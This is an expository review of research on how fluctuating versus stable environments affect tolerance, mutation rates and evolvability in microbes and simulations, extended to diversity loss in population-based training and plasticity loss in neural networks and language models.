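Even a population that adapts to variation may not become more tolerant in general. Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, kept 90 populations at a constant 30 °C and another 90 in temperatures that moved between 20, 30 and 40 °C every two hours. After 79 days, bacteria from the variable regime produced more biomass than the others under rapid fluctuation, but not at a constant 20, 30 or 40 °C, and they grew more slowly at a constant 30 °C. They were better at handling the changes themselves, perhaps because of proteins that protect cells during short bursts of heat. Tolerance curves measured at constant temperatures cannot show this ability.

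Two of the strains in the experiment by Lambros and colleagues had adapted to the alternation in a similar way. At 15 °C, they grew at least as fast as their ancestor if they had just come from 43 °C, but more slowly than their ancestor if they had already been at 15 °C.

Fluctuating salinity did not produce generalists in another bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*. According to *Rapid evolutionary adaptation to elevated salt concentrations in pathogenic freshwater bacteria*, strains that evolved in constantly high salt grew better at every salinity tested than strains that evolved in fluctuating salt. The strains from fluctuating salt may have adapted mainly to the average concentration, but the experiment had no treatment held constant at that concentration to test this.

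The outcome can also differ between species in the same regime. In *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity*, Greenrod, Cazares and colleagues (2026) moved two bacteria-infecting viruses between 37 and 42 °C every day. One virus became a typical compromise. At 42 °C it reached about 400 times the density of lines that had evolved at 37 °C, but only about 1/300 of the density of lines that had evolved at 42 °C. The other virus, which had tolerated both temperatures from the start, matched the specialists at each. When the two viruses evolved together and competed for hosts, the first adapted to heat faster, while the second adapted less than it had alone.

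McEnany and Good give one reason why selection in very large populations may favor specialist mutations even when conditions alternate. Many useful mutations compete in these populations, and a lineage survives only if it keeps acquiring new ones. A mutation that is very useful in one condition becomes common while that condition lasts. Its many carriers then produce more new mutations, which help the lineage through the next unfavorable period. In the simulations, a specialist mutation could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a generalist mutation with the same geometric mean fitness. The population may still end up broadly adapted, because one lineage can collect specialist mutations for both conditions.

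### When the pattern of variation changes

In the second part of their simulations, Botero and colleagues tested what happens to well-adapted populations when the pattern of variation itself changes. They moved populations that had evolved under one combination of speed and predictability to another, and followed them for up to 1,000 more generations. Population size could now fall. Even an individual that matched the temperature perfectly and lost no fitness to plasticity left only 2.2 offspring on average.

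Populations coped with fairly large changes as long as the same strategy still worked, but even a small change could destroy them if the new pattern required a different strategy. In one example, the temperature completed a cycle every generation and the correlation between cue and temperature dropped from 0.3 to 0.2. The difference is hard to see in a graph, but plastic individuals now left fewer than one offspring each, and the population began to shrink at once. Most such populations died out, though a few acquired the necessary mutations in time and recovered.

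Some of these extinctions occurred because the new conditions were harsh for any population. Where change is fast and unpredictable, many simulated populations died out even if they had evolved there. But populations that moved from an environment favoring one strategy to an environment favoring another faced a higher risk than those that had evolved in the new environment, sometimes even when the new environment was easier to live in. A plastic population needs changes in almost all the genes in the model to become a bet-hedging one, and a shrinking population produces few mutations. Moving from lifelong plasticity to plasticity during development takes much less genetic change, and populations were much more likely to survive it.

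These populations had lived with constant change for 50,000 generations, yet a slight shift in the pattern of variation could still wipe them out. A history of variation protects a population against more variation of the same kind. Snowshoe hares, which change coat color with the seasons, may be a real example. Botero and colleagues cite evidence that the hares are now under strong selection because snow cover is less predictable.

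No one knows how often real species are close to such a threshold. In the model, how close they are depends on how much fitness individuals lose by being plastic and how many offspring they can have. The greater the loss, the more predictable the environment must be for plasticity to be worthwhile, so a smaller drop in predictability is enough to put a population at risk. Species that reproduce slowly are also at greater risk because they recover less easily from a fall in numbers. Botero and colleagues suggest testing these predictions with microbes, whose environments researchers can control.

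### Broad tolerance without change over time

Conditions can also vary from place to place while staying the same over time. *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) uses a simple simulation to test whether such variation is enough to maintain generalists. Each individual has a tolerance curve with a preferred condition and a width, and wider curves are lower, as in the worked example. The paper calls the width "plasticity", but it is what this report calls broad tolerance. The world contains between 1 and 100 niches with slightly different conditions, and an individual can reproduce in any niche that its curve covers.

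With a single niche and constant conditions, the width shrank almost to nothing, as the standard view predicts. With many niches in a poor environment, where each niche has room for very few individuals, broad tolerance could persist for the whole simulation even though conditions never changed. In a world of 100 niches, for example, a typical niche holds two individuals in one of the poor settings and 40 in a rich one. When niches are this small, an individual that can use several of them has more chances to reproduce, which makes up for its lower peak. In rich environments this advantage disappeared and narrow types dominated.

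The result also depends on how the simulation chooses parents. In the main version, individuals compete separately within each niche, and fitter ones are more likely to reproduce. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compared this with selection across the whole population, in which the fittest individuals reproduce wherever they live. Under constant conditions, whole-population selection left almost no tolerance or diversity, and the population occupied only one of the 100 available niches.

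They then let conditions rise and fall in a regular cycle. With 100 niches and competition within each, populations survived small swings at any speed and very large ones if the cycle was slow. More niches let populations survive large swings in faster cycles. Under whole-population selection, populations survived only very small swings. Local competition was not enough by itself, because populations did just as badly when parents were chosen at random within each niche, regardless of fitness. These populations spread across many niches and had wider curves, but they stopped adapting to the changing conditions.

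Random changes from one generation to the next were even harder to survive. With a single niche, every population died out at the noise levels that Nisioti and Moulin-Frier tested. With many niches, populations could withstand more noise when individuals competed locally than when selection acted across the whole population. Whole-population selection produced only narrow specialists in much the same place, and moderate noise killed them early.

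## How environmental change shapes the capacity to evolve

The few populations that recovered in the simulations by Botero and colleagues did so because useful mutations arose in time. Two populations that are equally badly adapted just after a shock can have very different chances of recovering if one produces useful mutants faster.

That speed has two sources: how often mutations occur, and what the available mutations do. Suppose a population has *N* births per generation, each offspring carries *U* new mutations on average, and a fraction *f* of mutations would help in the new conditions. The number of useful mutants per generation is then about

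N · U · f

The rescue models combined *U* and *f* into a single rate, *u*. Separating them is useful because doubling *U* also doubles the number of harmful mutations, while raising *f* does not. But the value of *f* depends on which environment comes next. A genotype can be one mutation away from a form that suits the cold but many mutations away from any form that suits salt. Biologists call the mutants that a genotype can reach in one or two steps its *mutational neighborhood*.

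Selection acts on present fitness, but it can raise *f* for a future environment if environments recur. When conditions alternate, a lineage that is one mutation away from the form suited to the other environment recovers sooner after each switch than a lineage that is five mutations away, and over many switches the closer lineage takes over. In constant conditions, selection does not favor lineages for being closer to another form.

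### Circuits that had to switch goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed in 2005, using simulated logic circuits, that the way goals change can affect the design that evolves. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) used the same kind of circuit to study how quickly populations adapt. Each circuit receives four yes-or-no inputs, x, y, w and z, and gives one output. Its genome determines how its parts are wired, and its fitness is the share of possible input combinations for which the output is right.

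One goal was for the circuit to answer yes if x differs from y or if w differs from z. A related goal was to answer yes if x *equals* y or if w differs from z. Some populations were selected for the first goal for the whole run. For others, the goal switched every 20 generations, in runs of 100,000 generations. Kashtan and Alon called these *modularly varying goals* because every goal consisted of the same kinds of sub-problems. Circuits that evolved under them had a separate part for each comparison, unlike the tangled circuits that evolved under a fixed goal.

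Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could adapt to each switch quickly, often in one generation and with only one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed, when that goal changed, about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues found similar results for simulated RNA molecules that had to fold into a given shape. In both systems, the genomes contained a few positions where a single mutation converted a whole part from one useful form to another.

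Parter and colleagues then set goals that none of the populations had met. If the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the populations with changing goals won about 75% of direct competitions between circuits and 68% of those between RNA molecules. If one part was itself new, the circuits still won about 70% of the time, but the RNA molecules had no significant advantage. For circuits with a randomly chosen goal, the two sides won equally often. The populations had become better at evolving toward new goals only when those goals were built like the old ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* treats this as the same problem a learning system faces when it must handle cases outside its training examples.

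This ability disappeared much faster than it had evolved. When Parter and colleagues kept the last goal constant, the circuits' tendency to produce useful variants fell within a few tens of generations, provided that selection also slightly favored smaller circuits. Circuits that could switch easily between goals usually contained more gates than the current goal required, and this selection removed the surplus. Similar trade-offs lead to the loss of unused abilities, but here the population lost an ability to change.

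Changing goals may also help populations reach a single goal sooner. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that modularly varying goals can speed up evolution dramatically compared with a constant goal, and proposes a mechanism in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

### Mutation rates in digital organisms

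The circuit experiments concerned the effects of mutations. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues also let the mutation rate evolve. They used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for space. Programs that perform certain logical tasks get more processing time, so they copy themselves faster.

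Every program was 100 instructions long, and the world held up to 22,500 of them. Environment A rewarded three tasks and penalized three others, and environment B did the reverse. No program could therefore do well in both. Kumawat and colleagues compared six regimes over about 30,000 generations, with 20 populations in each:

- constant A
- constant B
- switching between A and B every 3 generations on average
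- switching every 30 generations
- switching every 300 generations
- random change every 30 generations among 64 combinations of rewarded and penalized tasks

In the first set of runs, the mutation rate stayed at one error per thousand copied instructions, or about one mutation in every ten offspring. At the end of these runs, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program from each population and tested every possible mutant with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They counted the mutants that were perfectly suited to the other environment. The median count was 1 in populations from constant environment A, 0 in those from constant environment B, 4,556 in those whose environment switched every 300 generations, and about 45,800 (roughly 1.5% of all mutants tested) in those whose environment switched every 30.

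Such a neighborhood makes recovery almost immediate. A full world at this mutation rate produces around 2,000 mutants per generation. If even one in a hundred suits the other environment, about twenty are present whenever the environment switches. In the 30-generation regime, the winning lines of descent typically became perfectly adapted about a third of a generation after a switch.

Random change did not have this effect. Its median was only 16 mutants, not significantly different from constant A. A mutational neighborhood can reflect past environments only if the same environments recur.

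In the second set of runs, offspring inherited their parent's mutation rate with small random changes. From a starting rate of 1,000 errors per million instructions, the median fell to about 7 per million in constant environment A but stayed at about 900 per million when the environment switched every 30 generations. In a full world, these rates produce roughly 17 and 2,000 mutants per generation, respectively. Once a population is well adapted to constant conditions, most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so lineages that copy themselves more accurately leave more healthy descendants. Rates also became very low when the environment switched every 3 generations, probably because a mutant had too little time to spread before conditions changed back.

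Kumawat and colleagues describe the switching populations as evolving higher mutation rates, but the rates depended on the starting point. Populations whose environment switched every 30 generations rose only from 1 to about 1.9 mutations per ten thousand, while those in a constant environment fell from 1 to 0.16. The clearest difference is that the mutation rate dropped sharply in the stable populations but not in the switching ones.

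### What the transplants show

In a test that resembles a shock, Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved programs to an environment that rewarded 127 tasks, none of which had counted in A or B, and let them evolve for another 30,000 generations. Descendants of the original ancestor acquired a median of 30 tasks. Programs that had evolved their own mutation rates under 30-generation switching acquired a median of 42, and all 18 of those tested exceeded the ancestor's median. Programs from randomly changing environments also did better than the ancestor. Those from constant environments acquired fewer tasks than the ancestor, as did those from 3-generation switching, with a median of about 18.

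These programs differed in both their mutation rates and the rest of their genomes. To find out which was responsible, Kumawat and colleagues swapped the mutation rates between the two sets of runs.

| Programs from | Mutation rate in the new environment | Did the result depend on history? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate runs | One per thousand for all | No (P = 0.53) |
| Evolving-rate runs | The rate each had evolved | Yes |
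| Fixed-rate runs | Average rates from the evolving-rate runs | Yes |
| Evolving-rate runs | One per thousand for all | No (P = 0.62) |

The evolved mutation rates were enough to create the differences between programs with different histories, and those differences disappeared when all the programs mutated at a common rate. The mutational neighborhoods that helped so much between A and B made no detectable difference with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Programs that had spent 30,000 generations in a constant environment evolved slowly because they rarely mutated, and at the common rate they kept up with the rest.

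This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a stable history can slow later adaptation, but the slower populations were in no danger of extinction. The test counted tasks acquired over a very long time. A real population in decline may have only a few dozen generations, and a high mutation rate may already have damaged some of its abilities. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* reports that when *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* bacteria infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, high-level antibiotic resistance tends to emerge in strains with very high mutation rates, but accumulating damage eventually makes these strains worse at competing and at colonizing new environments.

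The experiment by Kumawat and colleagues may also have made mutation more important than it is in nature. Their programs could not sense the environment, so phenotypic plasticity was impossible, and the penalties ruled out generalists, which left mutation as the only way to adapt to environmental change.

### Survival of the flattest

A high mutation rate changes which genotypes win even if the environment stays the same. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors under identical conditions, except that one had a fourfold higher mutation rate. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-rate one. When the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the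 slower one won in every pair once the mutation rate was high enough.

The explanation is that a genotype has to leave offspring that still work. If it produces *w* offspring, each with *U* mutations on average, and a fraction *q* of mutations is lethal, then the number of working offspring is

w · e^(−Uq)

Suppose a fast genotype leaves three offspring but 90% of its mutations are lethal, while a slow one leaves two and only 30% of its mutations are lethal.

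| Mutations per offspring (U) | Working offspring, fast genotype | Working offspring, slow genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.74 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

Above about 0.7 mutations per offspring, slow-replicating genotypes outcompete fast-replicating ones. Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, describes the fast genotypes as occupying a high, narrow fitness peak and the slow ones as occupying a lower, flatter peak, where mutations reduce fitness less. The effect is therefore called "survival of the flattest". At these mutation rates, selection favors mutational robustness, the degree to which mutations leave fitness unchanged.

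Robustness can leave a population less prepared for another environment, because a genotype whose mutants all resemble it produces few useful alternatives. Kumawat and colleagues compared several fixed mutation rates. When the environment switched every 300 generations, higher rates led to fewer mutants suited to the other environment, as we would expect if the populations had moved to flatter regions of the fitness landscape. When it switched every 30 generations, higher rates led to more such mutants, up to a peak at about 1.8 errors per thousand instructions, apparently because the effect of frequent switching outweighed the tendency toward robustness.

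### One pair of environments or a hundred

Most studies of this kind use a single pair of environments, so their results might depend on the pair. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated the experiment with 105 pairs.

Their simulated organism is a row of 22 cells that share one network of interacting genes. At each step of development, the network raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in every cell, and the successive rows of activity form a two-dimensional pattern. Fitness measures how closely this pattern matches a target. Petak and colleagues made the targets with cellular automata, simple rules that color a grid row by row, with each square's color determined by the three nearest squares in the row above. They combined 15 rules with seven pairs of starting rows, so the two targets in a pair shared a rule but had different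 starting rows. An organism began developing from the same row as its current target.

Populations of 1,000 evolved for 10,000 generations, either with one target throughout or with a target that switched every 300 generations. Petak and colleagues compared the highest values the populations reached at any time, to avoid penalizing the switching populations for the drop after each change.

Changing the environment had no consistent effect on the fitness of the best individual, which was higher in the switching populations than in the constant ones in some pairs and lower in others. Average fitness, however, was generally higher with switching. In the 15 pairs that Petak and colleagues studied in detail, networks from switching populations were also more robust to mutations.

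Two of these pairs illustrate why the best individuals sometimes gained fitness and sometimes lost it. With rule 54, many mutations that were harmful in the first environment raised fitness in the second, so the population could improve as soon as conditions changed. With rule 122, the first environment led the population onto a wide plateau in the second, where fitness was low and almost no mutation changed it. This left the population worse placed than one made up of random networks. Petak and colleagues say that evolution in the first environment had "deceived" it. The only useful predictor of whether switching would improve the best solution was how widely fitness in the coming environment varied among a network's mutants just before the switch. The overlap between the two targets and their difficulty did not predict the outcome.

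Biologists have often argued that changing environments help populations escape mediocre solutions. Petak and colleagues also tested random disturbance alone. In some runs they kept the target constant but gave every individual a burst of random mutations every 300 generations. This raised both maximum and average fitness in 13 of the 15 landscapes tested. Selecting briefly for random patterns worked about equally well. Random disturbance thus improved fitness more reliably than a second environment did, and different landscapes gained most from each.

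The speed of switching improved less often than the earlier studies might suggest. The share of offspring that outperformed their parents just after a switch grew in only two of the 15 pairs. In two others, the populations evolved phenotypic plasticity instead, so that one network could produce both targets, depending on the starting row. Some of these networks also produced the right pattern from starting rows they had not encountered before. In many of the remaining pairs, evolvability did not increase by any of Petak and colleagues' measures.

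### Why the studies disagree about robustness

Petak and colleagues found more robustness after environmental change, while Parter and colleagues found more under a fixed goal. In *Evolution of Robustness and Plasticity under Environmental Fluctuation*, Kaneko (2012) likewise reports that simulated gene networks under a single fixed condition become more robust if their development is noisy enough, and that they respond less to new conditions.

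The difference may come from how well the constant populations had solved their task. Once every individual has a perfect solution, lineages can drift among equivalent genotypes, and those surrounded by other perfect genotypes leave the most healthy offspring. Parter and colleagues describe their fixed-goal populations as moving toward the center of a region of perfect genotypes, while changing goals kept populations at its edge, close to the solutions for earlier goals. In the study by Petak and colleagues, most of the constant populations were stuck on narrow local peaks. Switching environments made populations travel further, and a population is more likely to remain on a wide peak than on a narrow one after 300 generations of adapting to a different environment.

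If this is right, a long stable period can produce either brittle or robust populations, depending on whether they get stuck before reaching a good solution. Nobody has tested this explanation across all these systems. The systems also differ in how they select parents, which Petak and colleagues think could affect the results.

Some noise in development may allow robustness and adaptability to coexist. In Kaneko's simulations with changing environments, populations adapted best to new conditions at an intermediate level of noise, near the level at which the networks would lose their robustness.

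### A genetic switch in bacteria

The best evidence from living organisms comes from a three-year experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) required lineages to alternate between a form that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid and a form that makes no cellulose. Each round started from a single cell's descendants, so the other form always had to arise again by mutation. A lineage had six days to lose the mat-building form and three days to regain it.

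The researchers kept four groups of eight lineages. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen successful lineage from the same group. Selection therefore acted both on cells, which competed to grow within a tube, and on lineages, which competed between tubes to keep producing the next form. Without the replacements, all four groups would have died out early.

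One group died out anyway, around the 48th switch. In two others, the descendants of a mutator took over, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times the normal level throughout the genome. In the fourth group, the overall mutation rate did not change, but one short stretch of DNA evolved to be extremely prone to mutation.

The stretch, GGTGCCC, lies in a gene whose protein keeps cellulose production off. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of these seven letters shifts the reading of everything after it, which disables the protein and turns cellulose production on. If the cell loses the extra copy, or gains two more to make 21 extra letters, the reading is correct again and production stops. Repeated sequences make such errors likely because the two strands of DNA can slip against each other during copying, and each added repeat gives them more ways to slip.

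Barnett and colleagues reconstructed how this switch evolved. Over dozens of transitions, some mutations damaged the gene's protein, and later ones compensated by making the cell read the gene more actively, until its activity was about 30 times the original level. Each mutation spread because it produced the form the cells needed at the time. But heavily used genes also mutate more, which made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. The rate of reading-shift mutations in the gene rose threefold before any extra copy appeared, another 150-fold with one extra copy, and to more than 10,000 times the original rate with five. As lineages came to rely on the repeat, the share that died at each transition fell from 26% to 10%.

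A harsher follow-up favored even longer repeats. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages with one extra copy, reduced the population size thirtyfold and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those lineages failed at the next switch. The lineages that had instead gained copies survived, and after ten switches they carried eight extra copies on average and up to 16.

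The switch also left more time for other improvements, because a cell that changes form early in the six days has longer to acquire and spread beneficial mutations. Mat-building lineages that changed form through the repeat carried an additional mutation in 21% of cases, compared with 6% for those that changed by other means. At least some of these mutations increased fitness. The mutator groups may have had a similar advantage in time, but they also risked damage throughout the genome.

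Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime contrived, and only one group in four evolved the switch. But disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing to escape the immune system, have many similar repeats in genes that affect their contact with the host. Such a switch prepares a lineage for a change it has met many times. Barnett and colleagues suggest that several switches could produce enough combinations to help in new situations, but they did not test their bacteria in an unfamiliar environment.

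### Evolvability gained under constant selection

Evolvability can also increase without a changing environment. Lehman and Miikkulainen's simulated mass extinctions increased it while the task stayed the same, and experiments on proteins show that steady selection can do so too. A team led by Andreas Wagner at the University of Zurich put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into *E. coli* and selected it either strongly or weakly for its existing color, then selected all the populations for green. Those with a history of strong selection evolved green faster. Li, Majic and Westmann explain in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) that strong selection had produced proteins that folded better and therefore tolerated more mutations, including those needed for green.

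The experiment shows that selection for one unchanging function can leave a population *more* able to evolve another. It cannot show that stability is better than variation, because it compared strong with weak selection, not constant with changing conditions.

As the rescue models suggested, mutations that have no effect under the old conditions can also help. Li and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers first let the yellow protein accumulate mutations that did not affect its function, then selected for green. Populations with this hidden variation improved faster, reached higher fitness, and evolved more varied solutions than populations without it.

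The kind of mutation also matters. DNA copying makes some errors much more often than others, and Deepa Agashe and colleagues engineered *E. coli* strains with different error patterns. According to Li and colleagues, strains that made normally rare errors more often had access to a wider range of beneficial mutations. Strains that exaggerated the usual pattern soon had fewer beneficial mutations available, with a reduction of up to tenfold, possibly because a lineage that has long produced the same kinds of mutations has already used many of the good ones.

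## Selection and lost diversity in population-based training

In population-based training, a program does the selecting by a written rule, so we can follow the loss of variation step by step. Jaderberg and colleagues start with a set of networks that have different random weights and different settings. One of the settings is the *learning rate*, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The procedure then repeats these steps:

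1. Each network trains separately with its own settings.
2. The program measures the network's current score, such as its average reward over the last ten games.
3. Once the network has trained for a set period since its last comparison, the program ranks it against the others.
4. If the network is in the bottom fifth, the program overwrites its weights and settings with those of a network picked at random from the top fifth.
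5. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and the copy resumes training.

At the end of training, the developers keep the network with the highest score. The usual baseline is *random search*, which trains the same number of networks with randomly chosen settings and never copies any of them. On 15 navigation and memory tasks, population-based training raised the best agent's average score from 93% of human performance to 106%. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181%. Part of the gain comes from the fact that an agent that finds a good strategy by luck is soon copied.

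### How quickly one ancestor takes over

Suppose there are 20 agents, and in every round copies of the top four replace the worst four. Suppose also that a copy is always exactly as good as its parent, so the ranking of the family lines never changes. If the program shares the copies out evenly, the population develops like this:

| Round | Agents descended from the best founder | Founders with any descendants left |
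|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 |

From the third round on, the best founder's lineage holds all four top places and gains four agents per round. After six rounds, 19 of the 20 founders have no descendants.

Takeover also happens if scores are pure luck and the ranking is reshuffled every round, but it takes longer. Twenty agents form 190 pairs. After each round, four of these pairs consist of a parent and its new copy, and on average another 1.5 consist of two copies of the same parent. The chance that two randomly chosen agents had the same parent in the last round is therefore 5.5/190, or about 2.9%. On average, the most recent common ancestor of two agents is about 35 rounds back, and that of all 20 agents is about 65 rounds back.

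Real scores depend on ability and luck, so real populations should fall between 6 and 65 rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 250 million steps and compared them every 1 to 10 million steps, which allows 25 to 250 rounds. They drew family trees for two experiments, and in both, all the final agents descended from a single initial agent, although some large branches survived for a long time before dying out.

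Descendants of one ancestor differ because they keep training separately and with different settings. But the number of founding lines can only fall. Changing a copy's settings does not bring back the weights of a lost line, just as the beetles did not regain lost gene versions after their bottleneck.

Population-based training performs worst with small populations. On the Atari game Amidar, it scored 1,511 on average with 10 agents, below random search with 1,742. With 20 agents it scored 2,454 against 1,645, and with 80 it scored 3,018 against 2,055. Jaderberg and colleagues think small populations get stuck because they have too little diversity to keep exploring.

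### Selecting on the current score

Population-based training is *greedy*, meaning it chooses agents by their current score rather than by what they could achieve later. In most of Izutsu and Lenski's mixtures of bacteria, slower founders eventually overtook the early leaders, but a program that overwrites a fifth of its population every round may eliminate similarly slow agents before they can catch up.

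The learning rate is the best-studied case. A high rate lets a network keep moving between different solutions. Lowering it makes the network settle into the nearest one, which usually raises its score at once. The program then copies the networks that settled early and overwrites those still moving between solutions. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (FIRE PBT) measured the resulting loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks classified 71.7% of test images correctly when trained with the learning-rate schedule that ordinary population-based training had found, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

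FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. The greediest group still selects networks by their current score. The others select networks that improve quickly when they continue training with the settings of the next, greedier group, and good weights pass down from these groups to the greediest one. The schedule it found reached 76.5%, recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy. The method assumes that of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

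*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by letting some agents train longer before selection. It divides 32 agents into four groups that undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Agents can move between groups, but when an agent from a fast group outperforms one in a slow group, the slow group copies only its weights, not its settings, so a learning rate that has fallen too early cannot spread there.

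They tested the method on five simulated bodies that learn to move. The table gives the best agent's typical score over seven runs.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Ordinary PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | Ordinary PBT, 1 billion steps | Multiple-frequencies PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
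| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training matched or beat random search on every task except Humanoid. After a billion steps, it trailed random search on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, its score barely rose over the last 950 million steps, while the score of random search, which selects no agents until the end, more than doubled. The new method beat ordinary population-based training by 12% (Hopper) to 147% (Walker2D).

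Doulazmi and colleagues also ran populations in which every agent kept the same fixed settings, so the program could only copy weights. These populations still sometimes did worse than 32 agents that trained independently. Since the settings were fixed, the likely cause is the loss of diversity from copying. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying alone beat independent training, and also adjusting the settings made the results worse. So greedy selection can do harm both when it copies weights and when it adjusts settings, and which matters more depends on the task.

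Another remedy is to restore variation by restarting the population whenever its progress stalls, as Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) do in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*. At each restart, about half of the networks get new random weights, while the others keep a shrunken version of good existing weights with noise added. The interval between selections also doubles. With eight agents, this method outperformed five earlier versions of population-based training on average over eight tasks. When the researchers allowed the earlier versions four times as much computing to find their best interval, one did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the old weights unchanged at a restart or discarding them all was substantially worse than partly resetting them. FIRE PBT came last in the comparison with earlier versions,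 probably because eight agents are too few to divide into groups.

In *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025), Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman compared five versions of population-based training and found that none was best on every kind of task. The greedier versions did better on tasks where short-term gains also help in the long run, and worse on the others.

The task stays the same throughout all of these experiments, so a shock did not cause the poor long-run results. The experiments do show that selection under constant conditions can remove what a population needs later, even if it is still learning the same task.

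### Networks that become worse at learning

Even without selection between networks, a network can lose its ability to adapt. In *loss of learning plasticity*, a network that has trained for a long time learns new material more slowly, or less well, than it once could. This differs from forgetting, in which a network does worse on what it learned before.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of pictures apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, through thousands of pairs. The tasks did not get harder. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can learn only very simple rules. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100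 kinds of object, five more at a time. Its earlier training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

In such networks, many units (artificial neurons) stop responding to almost any input, and the weights tend to grow. Dohare and colleagues got good results by giving a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights at every step. Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases.

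Neither symptom fully explains plasticity loss. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for both in language models. In a model with 53 million parameters (adjustable numbers), more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. A model with 12 million parameters lost more plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising early while its learning kept getting worse.

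### Is stable training or repeated change to blame?

A loss of diversity supports the claim that stability makes agents fragile if stable training causes the loss and changing conditions prevent it, but it is evidence against the claim if repeated change causes the loss.

Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, with both changing and constant friction between its feet and the floor. When the friction changed every 2 million steps, a standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. The same algorithm's performance collapsed even when the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. It improved for about 3 million steps and then declined, and after 20 million the ant failed in every attempt.

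Even when friction is constant, the data an agent learns from change as its behavior leads it into different situations. Language models allow a cleaner test because the text they train on does not depend on what they do.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained some models on eight languages in turn, switching every 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and others on a constant mixture of all eight. At intervals they copied each model, measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, and discarded it. Learning improved at first in most of the models, since knowing other languages helps, but it eventually got worse under both regimes. After 475 billion tokens of the constant mixture, or 320 billion tokens of changing languages, the model with 27 million parameters became slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been in its first test.

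Part of that gap may come from the timing of the first tests. The first test came after 40 billion tokens in the changing regime but after only 5 billion in the constant one, when the model had had less time to benefit from other languages, so its first result was an easier standard to meet. The researchers also tried the constant mixture only on their three smallest models. Still, nothing in these results suggests that changing the language protected the models. The constant mixture was also varied, since it always contained eight languages.

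Larger models kept their learning plasticity for longer. With *P* parameters, the decline under changing languages began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, slightly less than double. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. That is more than three times the size of the largest model in the study, and two of the smaller models fit the curve poorly.

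An independent result is close to this prediction. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different stages of its initial training and trained each one further to follow instructions. The version initially trained on 3 trillion tokens then followed instructions up to 3% less well than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better of the two before the further training. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts none for them until about 9 trillion.

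Springer and colleagues found a likely reason in smaller models. The same amount of random noise added to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained, which resembles a loss of mutational robustness in biology. Further training also changes the weights, so it can destroy more of what a longer-trained model had already learned.

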